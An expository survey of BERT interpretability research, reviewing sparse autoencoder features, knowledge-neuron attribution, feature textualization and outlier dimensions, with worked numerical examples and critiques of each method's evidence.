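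In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this kind of failure occurs. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, so the failures were usually due to the features rather than the texts. Average sensitivity also fell as the dictionaries grew from 65,000 features to a million.

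These results come from models that predict the next word, and Tian and colleagues had to exclude almost 80% of the features in the largest dictionary, for reasons such as being too rare to test. Still, the penalty on active features causes absorption, and sparse coding on BERT also uses such a penalty. Absorption wouldn't show up in the percentages for Yun and colleagues' sentence patterns, but one could test for it by writing new unit conversions and counting how many activate factor 13. Yun and colleagues don't say how many factors their dictionary has, which makes it harder to judge how likely splitting and absorption are.

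The penalty can also create composite features. Suppose BERT stores "first name" along one direction and "German" along another at right angles to it, and a German first name has an activation of 1 along both. Two separate factors need coefficients that add up to 2. A single factor for German first names, halfway between the two directions, needs a coefficient of only √2 ≈ 1.41. If the dictionary has room for it, the penalty favours the combined factor, even if BERT's later layers use the two properties separately. A factor for a combination of properties is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses the combination as a unit.

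Some information may not be sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on a large share of tokens, which other researchers had often dismissed as training noise. They found that many of these features track meaningful properties, including position and part of speech. This may help explain why Yun and colleagues show no factor for all nouns, although probes find word class easily. The dense features also follow a different order from the three levels in BERT, with structural features first, semantic ones in the middle layers, and features related to the model's output at the end. Because these features are dense and come from next-word models, they don't refute Yun and colleagues' order, but they make it doubtful that every kind of feature progresses from words to longer patterns.

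The factors in a dictionary also depend on the text used to train it. Yun and colleagues' examples appear to come from Wikipedia, where biographies, warships, football seasons and pop songs are common. A dictionary learned from medical notes would probably lack a factor for football seasons, even with the same BERT model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that sampling more text from specialised fields makes rare concepts easier to find, but a concept missing from a dictionary may still be present in the model.

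Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe an experiment on artificial data, where the true features are known. An autoencoder that kept 20 coefficients per input recovered 98.4% of the 128 features, but with 50 coefficients it recovered only 23.4%. Nobody knows the true features of BERT, or how many are active for a typical word, so researchers can't choose the number of coefficients this way. They can at least train several dictionaries of different sizes on different texts and check which features recur.

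### Features of the activations or of the model

A stable, well-labelled feature may still describe a pattern in BERT's vectors that BERT doesn't use. Sparse coding analyses only the vectors, which reflect many regularities of the training text. For example, Wikipedia biographies share a layout and vocabulary, so their vectors will resemble one another whether or not BERT uses "beginning of a biography" to predict words.

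Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims that studies often treat as one, namely that a method recovers the true features, that a label describes a feature correctly, that the model uses the feature in its own computation, and that the feature is useful for some task. They also grade the evidence for each claim. For a label, selected activating texts alone are weak evidence, correct predictions of activations on new texts are better, and tests with texts that almost fit the label are stronger still. By this standard, most of Yun and colleagues' labels have weak support. The labels for factors 30 and 35 have stronger support, from the Brown corpus and the edited sentences respectively. Yun and colleagues never change a factor inside the model, so their experiments don't show that BERT uses any of them.

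Doing so takes some care. The dictionary reconstructs a vector only approximately, so replacing the vector with an edited reconstruction also removes whatever the dictionary missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the remainder and changing only the feature:

new *x* = *x* + *W*_dec (new *z* − *z*)

In the example with three factors, the vector (1.2, 1.6) has a coefficient of 1.73 on (0.6, 0.8). Setting this coefficient to zero subtracts (1.038, 1.384) and leaves (0.162, 0.216). Replacing the vector with the edited reconstruction would instead give (0, 0).

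A successful edit still doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a case where the edited direction had two parts. One tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit transferred the signal from the first part to the second and changed the answer by a route the model hadn't used before. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use a feature, because removing it may have no effect if other parts of the model carry the same information.

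In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) try to avoid relying on the texts that activate a feature. They use the model's weights to calculate which words the feature makes more likely, then remove the feature to test the prediction. In 88% to 100% of pairs in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, removing a feature with a clear associated word changed that word's score more than removing a comparable feature did. But only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models had a coherent group of associated words. The others might have a role that such words wouldn't describe, such as directing attention.

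A similar test could be run on BERT. In "56 inches (140 [blank])", the missing word is probably "cm". If BERT uses factor 13 for unit conversions, removing it from layer 8 should make "cm" less likely in this blank but have little effect on "cm" in a sentence without a conversion. The control would be to remove an unrelated factor with an equally large activation.

For concepts that researchers can already name, simpler methods often work better. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that an evaluation on 113 classification tasks found that classifiers using sparse features did no better than those using the original activations. This result is unsurprising because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original vector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also reports wrong automatic labels and features that predicted a category but were unrelated to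 its meaning.

Peng and colleagues reply that these tests begin with a known concept, whereas sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Sparse coding has been useful in this way in the study of BERT. A researcher who wants the direction for tense should train a probe, but few would have trained one for unit conversions before factor 13 was found. Now that the category has a name, researchers can label examples of it and compare the factor with a supervised probe.

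## Feed-forward neurons tied to facts and to single words

BERT's feed-forward neurons help produce the layer vectors that sparse coding describes. Each neuron has its own output weights, so researchers can study how it affects a prediction as well as which texts activate it. Some have used this to look for neurons that store single facts, such as the capital of Ireland.

### Pattern detectors and output vectors

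A feed-forward block adds up the contributions of its neurons:

*y* = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + *c*

Here *a*ᵢ is a neuron's activation, *v*ᵢ its output weights and *c* a constant vector. In the memory interpretation from the introduction, a neuron's input weights are its key, or pattern detector, and its output weights are its value. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that this formula is almost the same as that of a key-value memory, an older design that compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted sum of stored values. Unlike the activations in a feed-forward block, the weights in that sum must add up to 1.

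A value can favour particular words because the model scores each candidate word by a dot product with the word's embedding. Suppose vectors have three numbers, the value is (1, −1, 0), and the embeddings are (2, 0, 1) for "Dublin" and (0, 1, 1) for "Paris". The dot products are 2 and −1, so an activation of 3 adds 6 to the score of "Dublin" and subtracts 3 from the score of "Paris". In BERT this calculation is only a rough guide, because later layers and the prediction step transform the value before it affects any word's score.

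Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a next-word model with 16 layers, not on BERT. They sampled ten neurons per layer, and a graduate student read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. The student found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 on, more were semantic, such as texts about TV shows.

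The annotators found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, and a pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 texts, so this doesn't establish that each key detects one thing. The values were harder to interpret. In the lower layers, a value's top word almost never matched the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In the upper layers it matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. For at least 68% of inputs, the top word of a whole block differed from the top word of every neuron in it. Predictions in this model mostly combine the outputs of hundreds of neurons, so searching for a handful of neurons per fact seems optimistic.

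### One fact through the procedure

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) ran that search in BERT-base-cased in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They count BERT as knowing that Dublin is the capital of Ireland if it correctly completes "The capital of Ireland is [blank]". Their 27,738 facts come from ParaRel, a set of expert-written templates. The facts fall into 34 types, called relations, with an average of 8.63 wordings per relation.

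For each wording, they scored every feed-forward neuron at the position of the blank. Let P(*a*) be the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's activation is fixed at *a*, and let *ā* be its normal activation. The score is

*ā* ∫₀¹ P′(*αā*) d*α*

where P′ is the slope of P. In practice, they raised the activation from 0 to *ā* in 20 steps and added up the estimated changes in probability. This technique is called integrated gradients. Here is an invented example with four steps and a normal activation of 4:

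| Activation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Dublin" | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The changes add up to 0.20. Someone who looked only at the last step would estimate 0.02 per unit, or 0.08 in all, because the probability has almost levelled off by then.

For each wording of a fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best neuron. If the best score were 0.25, the cut-off would be 0.05 and the neuron above would pass. They then compared wordings of the fact, such as "Ireland's capital is [blank]", and kept only the neurons that passed for more than 70% of them, or at least seven out of nine. This filter should remove neurons that respond to the grammar or vocabulary of one template.

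For the fact linking Ireland and Dublin, two neurons were left, number 2,141 in block 9 and number 1,122 in block 10. The average was 4.13 neurons per fact, and most were in the top layers. For each relation, Dai and colleagues adjusted the 70% threshold until the average number of neurons was between 2 and 5, so 4.13 doesn't measure how many neurons BERT uses for a fact.

### Suppressing, amplifying and rewriting

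Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and "Dublin" could easily remain BERT's first choice. For comparison, Dai and colleagues also selected neurons by activation instead of by score, with the same filter. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

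The suppression test partly repeats the selection. The formula varies one neuron at a time, so the integral equals P(*ā*) − P(0), the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero (0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 in the example). The procedure therefore picks neurons whose individual removal lowers the probability of the answer, and the test shows that removing several of them together lowers it too. Dai and colleagues do not mention using differently worded prompts for the test.

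Their results on web texts are more informative. They collected texts that mention both parts of a fact and blanked out the answer. The two Dublin neurons averaged an activation of 6.36 on a text that describes the city as Ireland's capital, but only 1.27 on one that calls it an iconic destination. "Dublin" was the missing word both times, so these neurons don't simply respond whenever that word is missing.

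These knowledge neurons might still respond to capital cities in general. Across all facts, knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mention both parts of the fact and 0.019 on texts that mention only the first part. In the second group, the blank stood for a random word, so a neuron that responds whenever the missing word is a capital would show the same difference. Texts about the capital of France would have been a better control.

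Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from each selected neuron's value vector and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. This is good evidence that the selected neurons' output affects the prediction, but weaker evidence that those neurons stored the fact. Adding a large multiple of the embedding of "Rome" to the value vector of any strongly active neuron should favour "Rome". Many random neurons have activations near zero, so changing their value vectors does little. The neurons selected by activation would have been a fairer comparison.

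In a last experiment, they erased whole relations by setting 20 neurons to zero. They measured the effect by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model seems to be choosing from. Erasing places of work raised perplexity from 58 to 140 on that relation and by 10% on others. Erasing places of birth raised it from 1,450 to 2,996 on that relation and by 1% on others. The starting value of 1,450 means that BERT could predict few of the birthplaces to begin with, so the result for places of work is better evidence.

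### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the procedure to grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They blanked out the determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") and searched for neurons that help BERT fill it in. They put each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun into 1,000 different sentences.

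One neuron in the tenth layer of BERT-base-cased passed for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". A neuron in the eleventh layer passed only for singular determiners, in 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that" (88% and 81% in the appendix). The thresholds and layers were similar to those for facts.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the neuron had been found using only the four determiners. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often modifies a plural one. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks how often words occur together, not a rule of grammar. Setting it to zero seldom changed which determiner BERT preferred. In the worst of four tests, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%.

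Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and that the idea of knowledge neurons is at best an oversimplification. *Truth Neurons* (2025), a later study of neurons linked to truthfulness, repeats that assessment. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, but it used T5-XL and GPT-J, two much larger models, so it is weak evidence about BERT.

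The grammar results are convincing evidence that the method isn't specific to facts. It finds neurons that raise the probability of whatever word belongs in the blank, as its formula implies. Some of those neurons could still be specific to a fact. The small effect on BERT's choices doesn't settle this either, because other neurons may carry the same information. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports groups of knowledge neurons whose functions partly overlap. Such overlap could explain why suppression often fails, but that explanation contradicts the claim that a handful of neurons holds the whole fact.

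Another argument is that a model that knows a fact should be able to use it when the wording changes. Anyone who believes that Rome is the capital of Canada, for example, should also name Canada when asked which country has Rome as its capital. Niu and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL, a next-word model, using ROME, a method that rewrites feed-forward weights. The edited model named Rome as Canada's capital but still continued a sentence about Rome with "the capital of Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". These failures show that the edits changed links between particular words, but they are weaker evidence about the original fact, which the model presumably learned from many differently worded sentences. A test on BERT could suppress the Dublin neurons and check whether the model also gets worse at completing "Dublin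 is the capital of [blank]".

The neuron lists in the appendix give some support to the word-based reading. When the blank is the noun instead of the determiner, as in "Craig explored that grocery [blank]", the search returns more than two dozen neurons for singular and for plural, rather than one for each. A single neuron can promote "these" and "those", but apparently not every plural noun. Neuron 942 in the eighth layer is listed for both "himself" and "herself", so it probably promotes such pronouns regardless of gender.

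### Facts, relations, entities or words

A neuron that helps BERT to complete "The capital of Ireland is [blank]" may do so for several reasons. Suppressing it in other sentences would help to tell them apart. The table gives the expected effect on the probability of the right answer:

| What the neuron promotes | Ireland's capital: Dublin | France's capital: Paris | Joyce's birthplace: Dublin | Ireland's currency: euro |
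|---|---|---|---|---|
| This one fact | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Capitals | Falls | Falls | Same | Same |
| The word "Dublin" | Falls | Same | Falls | Same |
| Place names | Falls | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Anything about Ireland | Falls | Same | Same | Falls |

Dai and colleagues didn't run this comparison, but they counted the neurons that pairs of facts share. Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 neurons on average, so some knowledge neurons are probably tied to the relation rather than to a single fact. The average falls to 0.09 when the relations differ. That is still about fifty times what random picks of four neurons per fact from the last three layers would give, so a few neurons recur across relations.

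Some facts must share neurons. At 4.13 neurons each, ParaRel's 27,738 facts would need about 115,000 neurons without sharing, roughly three times as many feed-forward neurons as BERT-base has, and BERT has also learned facts that ParaRel doesn't cover. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models in general and recommends sparse autoencoder features as better units for studying facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the neurons.

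Other researchers have questioned whether each fact has a fixed set of neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) finds that different wordings of some facts don't share a set of neurons, and proposes that the relevant neurons depend on the question. The filter across paraphrases would hide this, because it discards any neuron that matters for only a few wordings. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) holds the entity constant and varies the question, for example from a country's capital to its currency. It reports neurons in early layers through which a model accesses facts about an entity, though not for every entity. Dai and colleagues were unlikely to find such neurons because they examined only the position of the blank.

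The most direct challenge comes from *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), which applied the attribution method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a next-word model, with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust predictions in general, often towards common function words, and that attention supplies the facts.

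The lists of Niu and colleagues fit this account. Three of the five neurons they found for masculine pronouns in GPT-2 (numbers 1,611, 2,044 and 2,910 in the last layer) are also among Balogh's eight. A neuron that helps with "himself" as well as with capitals and planets is unlikely to store facts about capitals or planets.

The increase of 8 points is harder to interpret. Under Dai and colleagues' formula, removing a neuron with a positive score lowers the answer's probability, so removing 20 such neurons should raise it only if they interact strongly. Balogh may also have computed or ranked the scores differently. The result doesn't directly apply to BERT, where facts with different relations share almost no knowledge neurons. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's neurons store facts.

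New studies of knowledge neurons in masked models seem scarce, but the method is still in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses it to find neurons in large language models that are tied to knowledge about social bias, then strengthens those neurons to make the models less biased.

### Inputs built to excite a neuron

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, asked whether a single neuron stands for a word. Their neurons are hidden dimensions, measured just before the last rescaling in each layer, whereas the other studies examined inner feed-forward units. They constructed an input to activate each neuron as strongly as possible, rather than searching texts for strong activations. This method comes from computer vision, where it produces, for example, a picture of stripes for a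 neuron that detects stripes.

A word normally enters BERT as a list of 30,522 numbers, one for each vocabulary entry, with a 1 for the word and 0 everywhere else. Baeumel and colleagues allowed these numbers to take any value. They started from random numbers and changed them 5,000 times, each time in the direction that increased the activation of a chosen dimension. The input was this one artificial word between BERT's usual start and end tokens. They repeated this for 77 dimensions in each of the 12 layers of uncased BERT-base.

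The artificial words produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word for each dimension. The artificial words didn't closely resemble real ones. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest real word was 0.12, whereas "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For one dimension in layer 12, the nearest words were "contradictory", the name of a family of beetles, and "conflicting". In 99.7% of cases, the nearest real word wasn't the one that activated the dimension most.

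Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words. That is probably right, but the 3% figure is poor evidence for it. BERT never receives the optimised vectors in practice, and Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that these may be meaningless vectors that happen to excite the dimension. A dimension that responded to "river" and to no other word could still respond far more strongly to an artificial vector. A better test would compare the dimension's activation for its best word with its activations for all other words. Single-word inputs also can't reveal anything that depends on context.

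They then asked how many dimensions a word needs. For each of 100 words, they selected the dimensions that the word activated most, relative to the highest activation any word produced there. They constructed one input to excite the whole group and checked whether the original word was the nearest real word:

| Dimensions in the group | Original word is nearest |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 100 | 48% |
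| 250 | 67% |
| 450 | 65% |

From this they suggest that BERT encodes a word in a cluster of 250 to 450 neurons. A simpler explanation is that a word's embedding has 768 numbers, so exciting ten dimensions leaves most of them undetermined, while exciting a few hundred narrows them down. The experiment therefore estimates how many activations are needed to recover an embedding, which may differ from how many BERT needs to represent the word.

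A neuron that promotes "Dublin" or "those" is compatible with these results. Baeumel and colleagues looked for the input that activates a hidden dimension, while Dai and colleagues looked for feed-forward neurons that make a certain output more likely.

### Activation and effect

The experiments of Dai and colleagues show that a neuron can be very active yet have little effect on BERT's answers. The comparison neurons, which they selected by activation, had average activations between 2.2 and 2.5 on every kind of web text, but suppressing them hardly changed the answers. Suppressing the knowledge neurons had about twenty times the effect, yet someone who studied only the most active neurons would have missed them, because their activation averaged less than 0.5 even on texts that expressed their fact.

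Classifying a neuron by its effect also gives testable predictions. If a neuron promotes plural determiners, suppressing it should make "several" less likely, and it did. A label based on the texts that activate a neuron most depends more on the reader's judgement, and such texts from another dataset may suggest a different concept. But an effect on one blank doesn't show when the neuron becomes active or what it does in other sentences. The description of the plural neuron is useful because Niu and colleagues know both when it matters (when the blank is before a plural noun) and what it does then (favour words that often accompany plurals).

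In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) applied a version of integrated gradients to three BERT-based search models, which read a query and a passage together and score how relevant the passage is. They found that a few feed-forward neurons and attention heads were especially important, some of them only for subjects outside the training data. They note that the integrated-gradients scores measure a neuron's importance but not its role. For the attention heads, they examined which words attend to which. Heads in the early and middle layers match identical words in the query and the passage, and heads in the last layers match words with related meanings. A feed-forward neuron has no such pattern to inspect, so its role is harder to find.

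## Dimensions that carry position and word frequency

A few of BERT's hidden dimensions, called outlier dimensions, take far larger values than the rest for almost every token. Setting two of them to zero badly damages BERT's predictions, yet neither corresponds to a word class, a topic or a fact.

### How researchers found them

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) ran film reviews and Quora questions through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and looked for the smallest and largest number in each token's vector. In BERT-base, dimension 557 held the smallest number in 96.6% of 3.68 million vectors. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 held the largest number in every vector, and dimension 77 held the smallest in 88%.

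Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked at the model's weights instead. The rescaling after each block, called layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of a token's 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation. It then adjusts each dimension *i* separately:

*y*ᵢ = *γ*ᵢ*x̂*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ

Here *x̂*ᵢ is the normalised value, and the scaling factor *γ*ᵢ and bias *β*ᵢ are learned weights that are the same for every token. Kovaleva and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if both weights at the end of a layer were at least three standard deviations from the average (two for RoBERTa) in at least half of the layers. The outliers were dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT-base, and 77 and 588 in RoBERTa-base.

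The two studies agree on RoBERTa but not on BERT, probably because they used different trained copies of BERT. When Luo and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa, its main outlier was dimension 81. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of BERT-base have outliers in different dimensions. A result about dimension 308 therefore applies only to the copy in which it was found.

In the BERT-base model that Kovaleva and colleagues studied, dimension 308 has large values in most layers and dimension 381 has them in layers 7 to 10. In BERT-large, Luo and colleagues found large values in dimension 896 in layers 1 to 10, 678 in layers 10 to 17, 122 in layers 16 to 19, and 928 in layers 19 to 23, but none in the last layer.

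### What happens without them

Kovaleva and colleagues set the scaling factor and bias of the outlier dimensions to zero in every layer, which made these dimensions 0 for every token. In BERT-base, which has two outlier dimensions and 12 layers, this changes 48 of 110 million parameters. The table shows the effect on predicting masked words as perplexity, converted from the paper's loss values. The control is the average result of zeroing the same number of other dimensions, chosen at random 1,000 times.

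| Model | Outlier dimensions | Full model | Random dimensions off | Outliers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2 | 10 | 10 | 93 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 10 | 10 | 242 |
| mBERT | 3 | 7 | 7 | about 1,000 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 7 | 7 | about 2,600 |

They also fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE tasks and then switched the dimensions off. These are the changes in score for five of the tasks:

| Task | Full model | Random pair off | 308 off | 381 off | Both off |
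|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (STS-B) | 88.8 | 0.0 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 56.8 | −0.5 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 |
| Inference, large dataset (MNLI) | 84.1 | +0.3 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 92.5 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 87.2 | −1.1 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 |

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated this with five fine-tuning runs per task. They found almost the same drop on the large inference dataset, from 84.5 to 58.4. The score fell by 29 points instead of 9 on paraphrase, with large differences between runs. The damage is therefore well established, but it's still unclear which tasks suffer most.

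Antverg and Belinkov could zero hundreds of dimensions in multilingual BERT without changing its predictions, which seems to conflict with these results, but they changed only one layer at a time. Kovaleva and colleagues also saw little effect when they disabled the outliers in only the first or only the last layer, and the loss grew as they included more layers.

Setting an outlier dimension to zero could damage the model even if the dimension carried no important information. A dimension that was always −5 would not distinguish one token from another, but later layers would have learned to work with −5, and changing it to 0 would disrupt them. Dimension 381 may be partly like this. In layer 11, its scaling factor is only 0.185, against an average of 0.817, and its bias is 1.234, against an average of −0.040. Unless the normalised value is itself extreme, the output stays close to 1.2 for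 every token. Setting the dimensions to their average values instead of zero would show whether the damage comes from losing information or from disrupting later layers.

When Kovaleva and colleagues switched off both dimensions before fine-tuning, BERT lost at most 2.9 points on any task, so the model can learn to do without them.

### The position explanation

Luo and colleagues trace the outliers to the models' position vectors. In BERT-base, the vector for the first position already has its smallest value in dimension 557, while the other position vectors and the token vectors have no such outlier. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 has the largest value in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth position on.

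They then trained a linear probe to predict a token's position and measured each dimension's contribution as the absolute value of its weight times its activation. The outlier dimensions contributed most in every layer. But the probe has no constant term, which weakens the evidence that these dimensions encode position. A dimension that is large and nearly the same for every token can act as the constant term, and would then have a high contribution even if it contained no information about position.

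Their best evidence comes from training two RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia, one with position vectors and one without. Only the first developed outliers. But the second hardly learned to predict words. Its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the first, because without position vectors the model can't tell what order the words are in. In a smaller BERT that Kovaleva and colleagues trained, outliers emerged at about the time the model's predictions began to improve, so the second RoBERTa might lack outliers just because it learned so little. A better test would be to look for outliers in a model like ModernBERT, which learns to predict words without position vectors.

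### The frequency explanation

Puccetti and colleagues propose that the outliers reflect how often a token occurs in the training text. They found that the correlation between a token's frequency and the size of its value in dimensions 308 and 381 reached about 0.5 in some layers, far above that of random dimensions. A correlation of 0.5 means that frequency accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so these dimensions don't reflect frequency alone.

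For dimension 381, the correlation is highest in layers 4 to 6, where switching the dimension off also does the most harm. For dimension 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers, but switching the dimension off does the most harm near the final layer. RoBERTa's two outliers differ in a similar way.

The outliers also affect attention. In many BERT heads, most tokens attend to the same few tokens, usually CLS, punctuation, or SEP, the separator token that ends each passage. In an example from layer 10, this pattern disappeared when the outliers were switched off. Across 1,500 texts, tokens with large outlier values tended to receive more attention from other tokens. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that switching off the outliers hurts BERT's performance because the model can no longer focus on these special tokens, but they did not test this directly.

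When its outlier dimensions are removed, BERT predicts common words more often and rare ones less often. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) seems to describe the opposite role in next-word models. According to its full title, outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens, so removing them should make common words less likely. The damaged BERT may simply default to common words because they are more likely to be correct.

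To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on different versions of the text. The figures are accuracies on the large inference dataset:

| Training text | Full model | Most damaging outlier off |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Separator after every sentence, many common words replaced by random rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

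The third model supports the frequency explanation because it developed no seriously damaging outlier. The second fits less well, because making a very frequent token rarer increased the damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its only outlier. They also acknowledge that replacing words made the third model worse overall, which could weaken the effect. A good control would replace the same number of words with random words that are equally common, which would garble the text but keep the frequencies.

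### Whether the explanations conflict

The two explanations are compatible as descriptions of what the values track. The CLS token always comes first and is among the most frequent tokens, so it should stand out under either explanation. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found both patterns in one set of plots. In a layer's highest-variance dimension, tokens in the first position and full stops often have values distinct from those of all other tokens. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms may play a role, since BERT and RoBERTa each have two outliers that behave differently.

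The two explanations compete as claims about the cause, and neither is established. Puccetti and colleagues found outliers in an image model, which has no words to count, but none in a protein model or an audio model. They attribute the absence to those two models' small vocabularies. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter language model that researchers trained without the usual outliers by replacing Adam, the standard training algorithm. If the model's training text had the usual mix of common and rare words, skewed frequencies aren't enough to produce outliers.

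Recent work on large language models offers a third explanation. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a token has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts that this surplus attention tends to go to tokens near the start of the text, called attention sinks. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces outliers to the same constraint and reports that models train better when an explicit scaling mechanism replaces them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) treats BERT's outlier dimensions as early evidence of this phenomenon. On this account, position and frequency would matter only because a good sink has to be present in nearly every text, as the CLS token and full stops are. This fits the attention results for BERT well, though the experiments with explicit scaling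 were on other models.

### How one dimension dominates cosine similarity

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so a large value that nearly every token shares can make two tokens look almost identical. For example, two tokens might have the vectors (1, 2, 10) and (2, −1, 10), where the third number is the shared outlier. Without it, the dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so the similarity is 0. With it, the dot product is 100, both lengths are √105, and the similarity is 100/105 ≈ 0.95.

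Timkey and van Schijndel measured this effect on Wikipedia text by splitting the similarity of random token pairs into contributions from each of the 768 dimensions. In layers 2 to 12 of BERT, one dimension contributes between 67% and 88% of the average similarity. In layer 11, where the average similarity is 0.51, the top dimension contributes 88% of it and the next contributes 0.3%.

A large constant contribution would raise all similarities equally without changing their order, so they also tested whether the top dimension affects which pairs count as similar. After they removed it, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones in layer 11 and 21% in layer 12. Ranking word pairs by cosine similarity in these layers therefore reveals little about the other 767 dimensions.

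Their remedy is to standardise each dimension, using its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* over many tokens:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

If the third number in the example averages 10, it becomes 0 for both tokens. Standardising brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer of the four models tested, except the early layers of BERT. The last layers had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, but after standardising they did about as well as the middle ones.

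Luo and colleagues set the outliers to zero in the finished vectors. BERT's accuracy at deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences rose from 67.5% to 68.4%, and sentence similarity scores improved on all seven datasets. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, those scores got worse on five of the seven, so zeroing outliers isn't always safe. Standardising keeps the outliers but also enlarges dimensions that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise.

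### What this means for clusters and rankings

Ward's method and K-means use Euclidean distance, which is less vulnerable to outliers because it depends on the differences between vectors. In the example, the third number is 10 in both vectors, so it adds nothing to the distance of √10 (about 3.2). An outlier distorts the distance only if it varies between tokens. If the third number were 16 in the second vector, the distance would rise to 6.8.

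When Timkey and van Schijndel removed BERT's highest-variance dimension, the new distances between random pairs of representations explained 76% of the variance in the old ones in layer 10, 43% in layer 11 and 99% in layer 12. The clusters that Dalvi and colleagues named come from layer 12, the last layer, which suggests that removing the dimension would change them little. In comparisons across layers, however, a change at layer 11 may partly reflect a single dimension. Clustering also depends mostly on close neighbours rather than random pairs, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on those.

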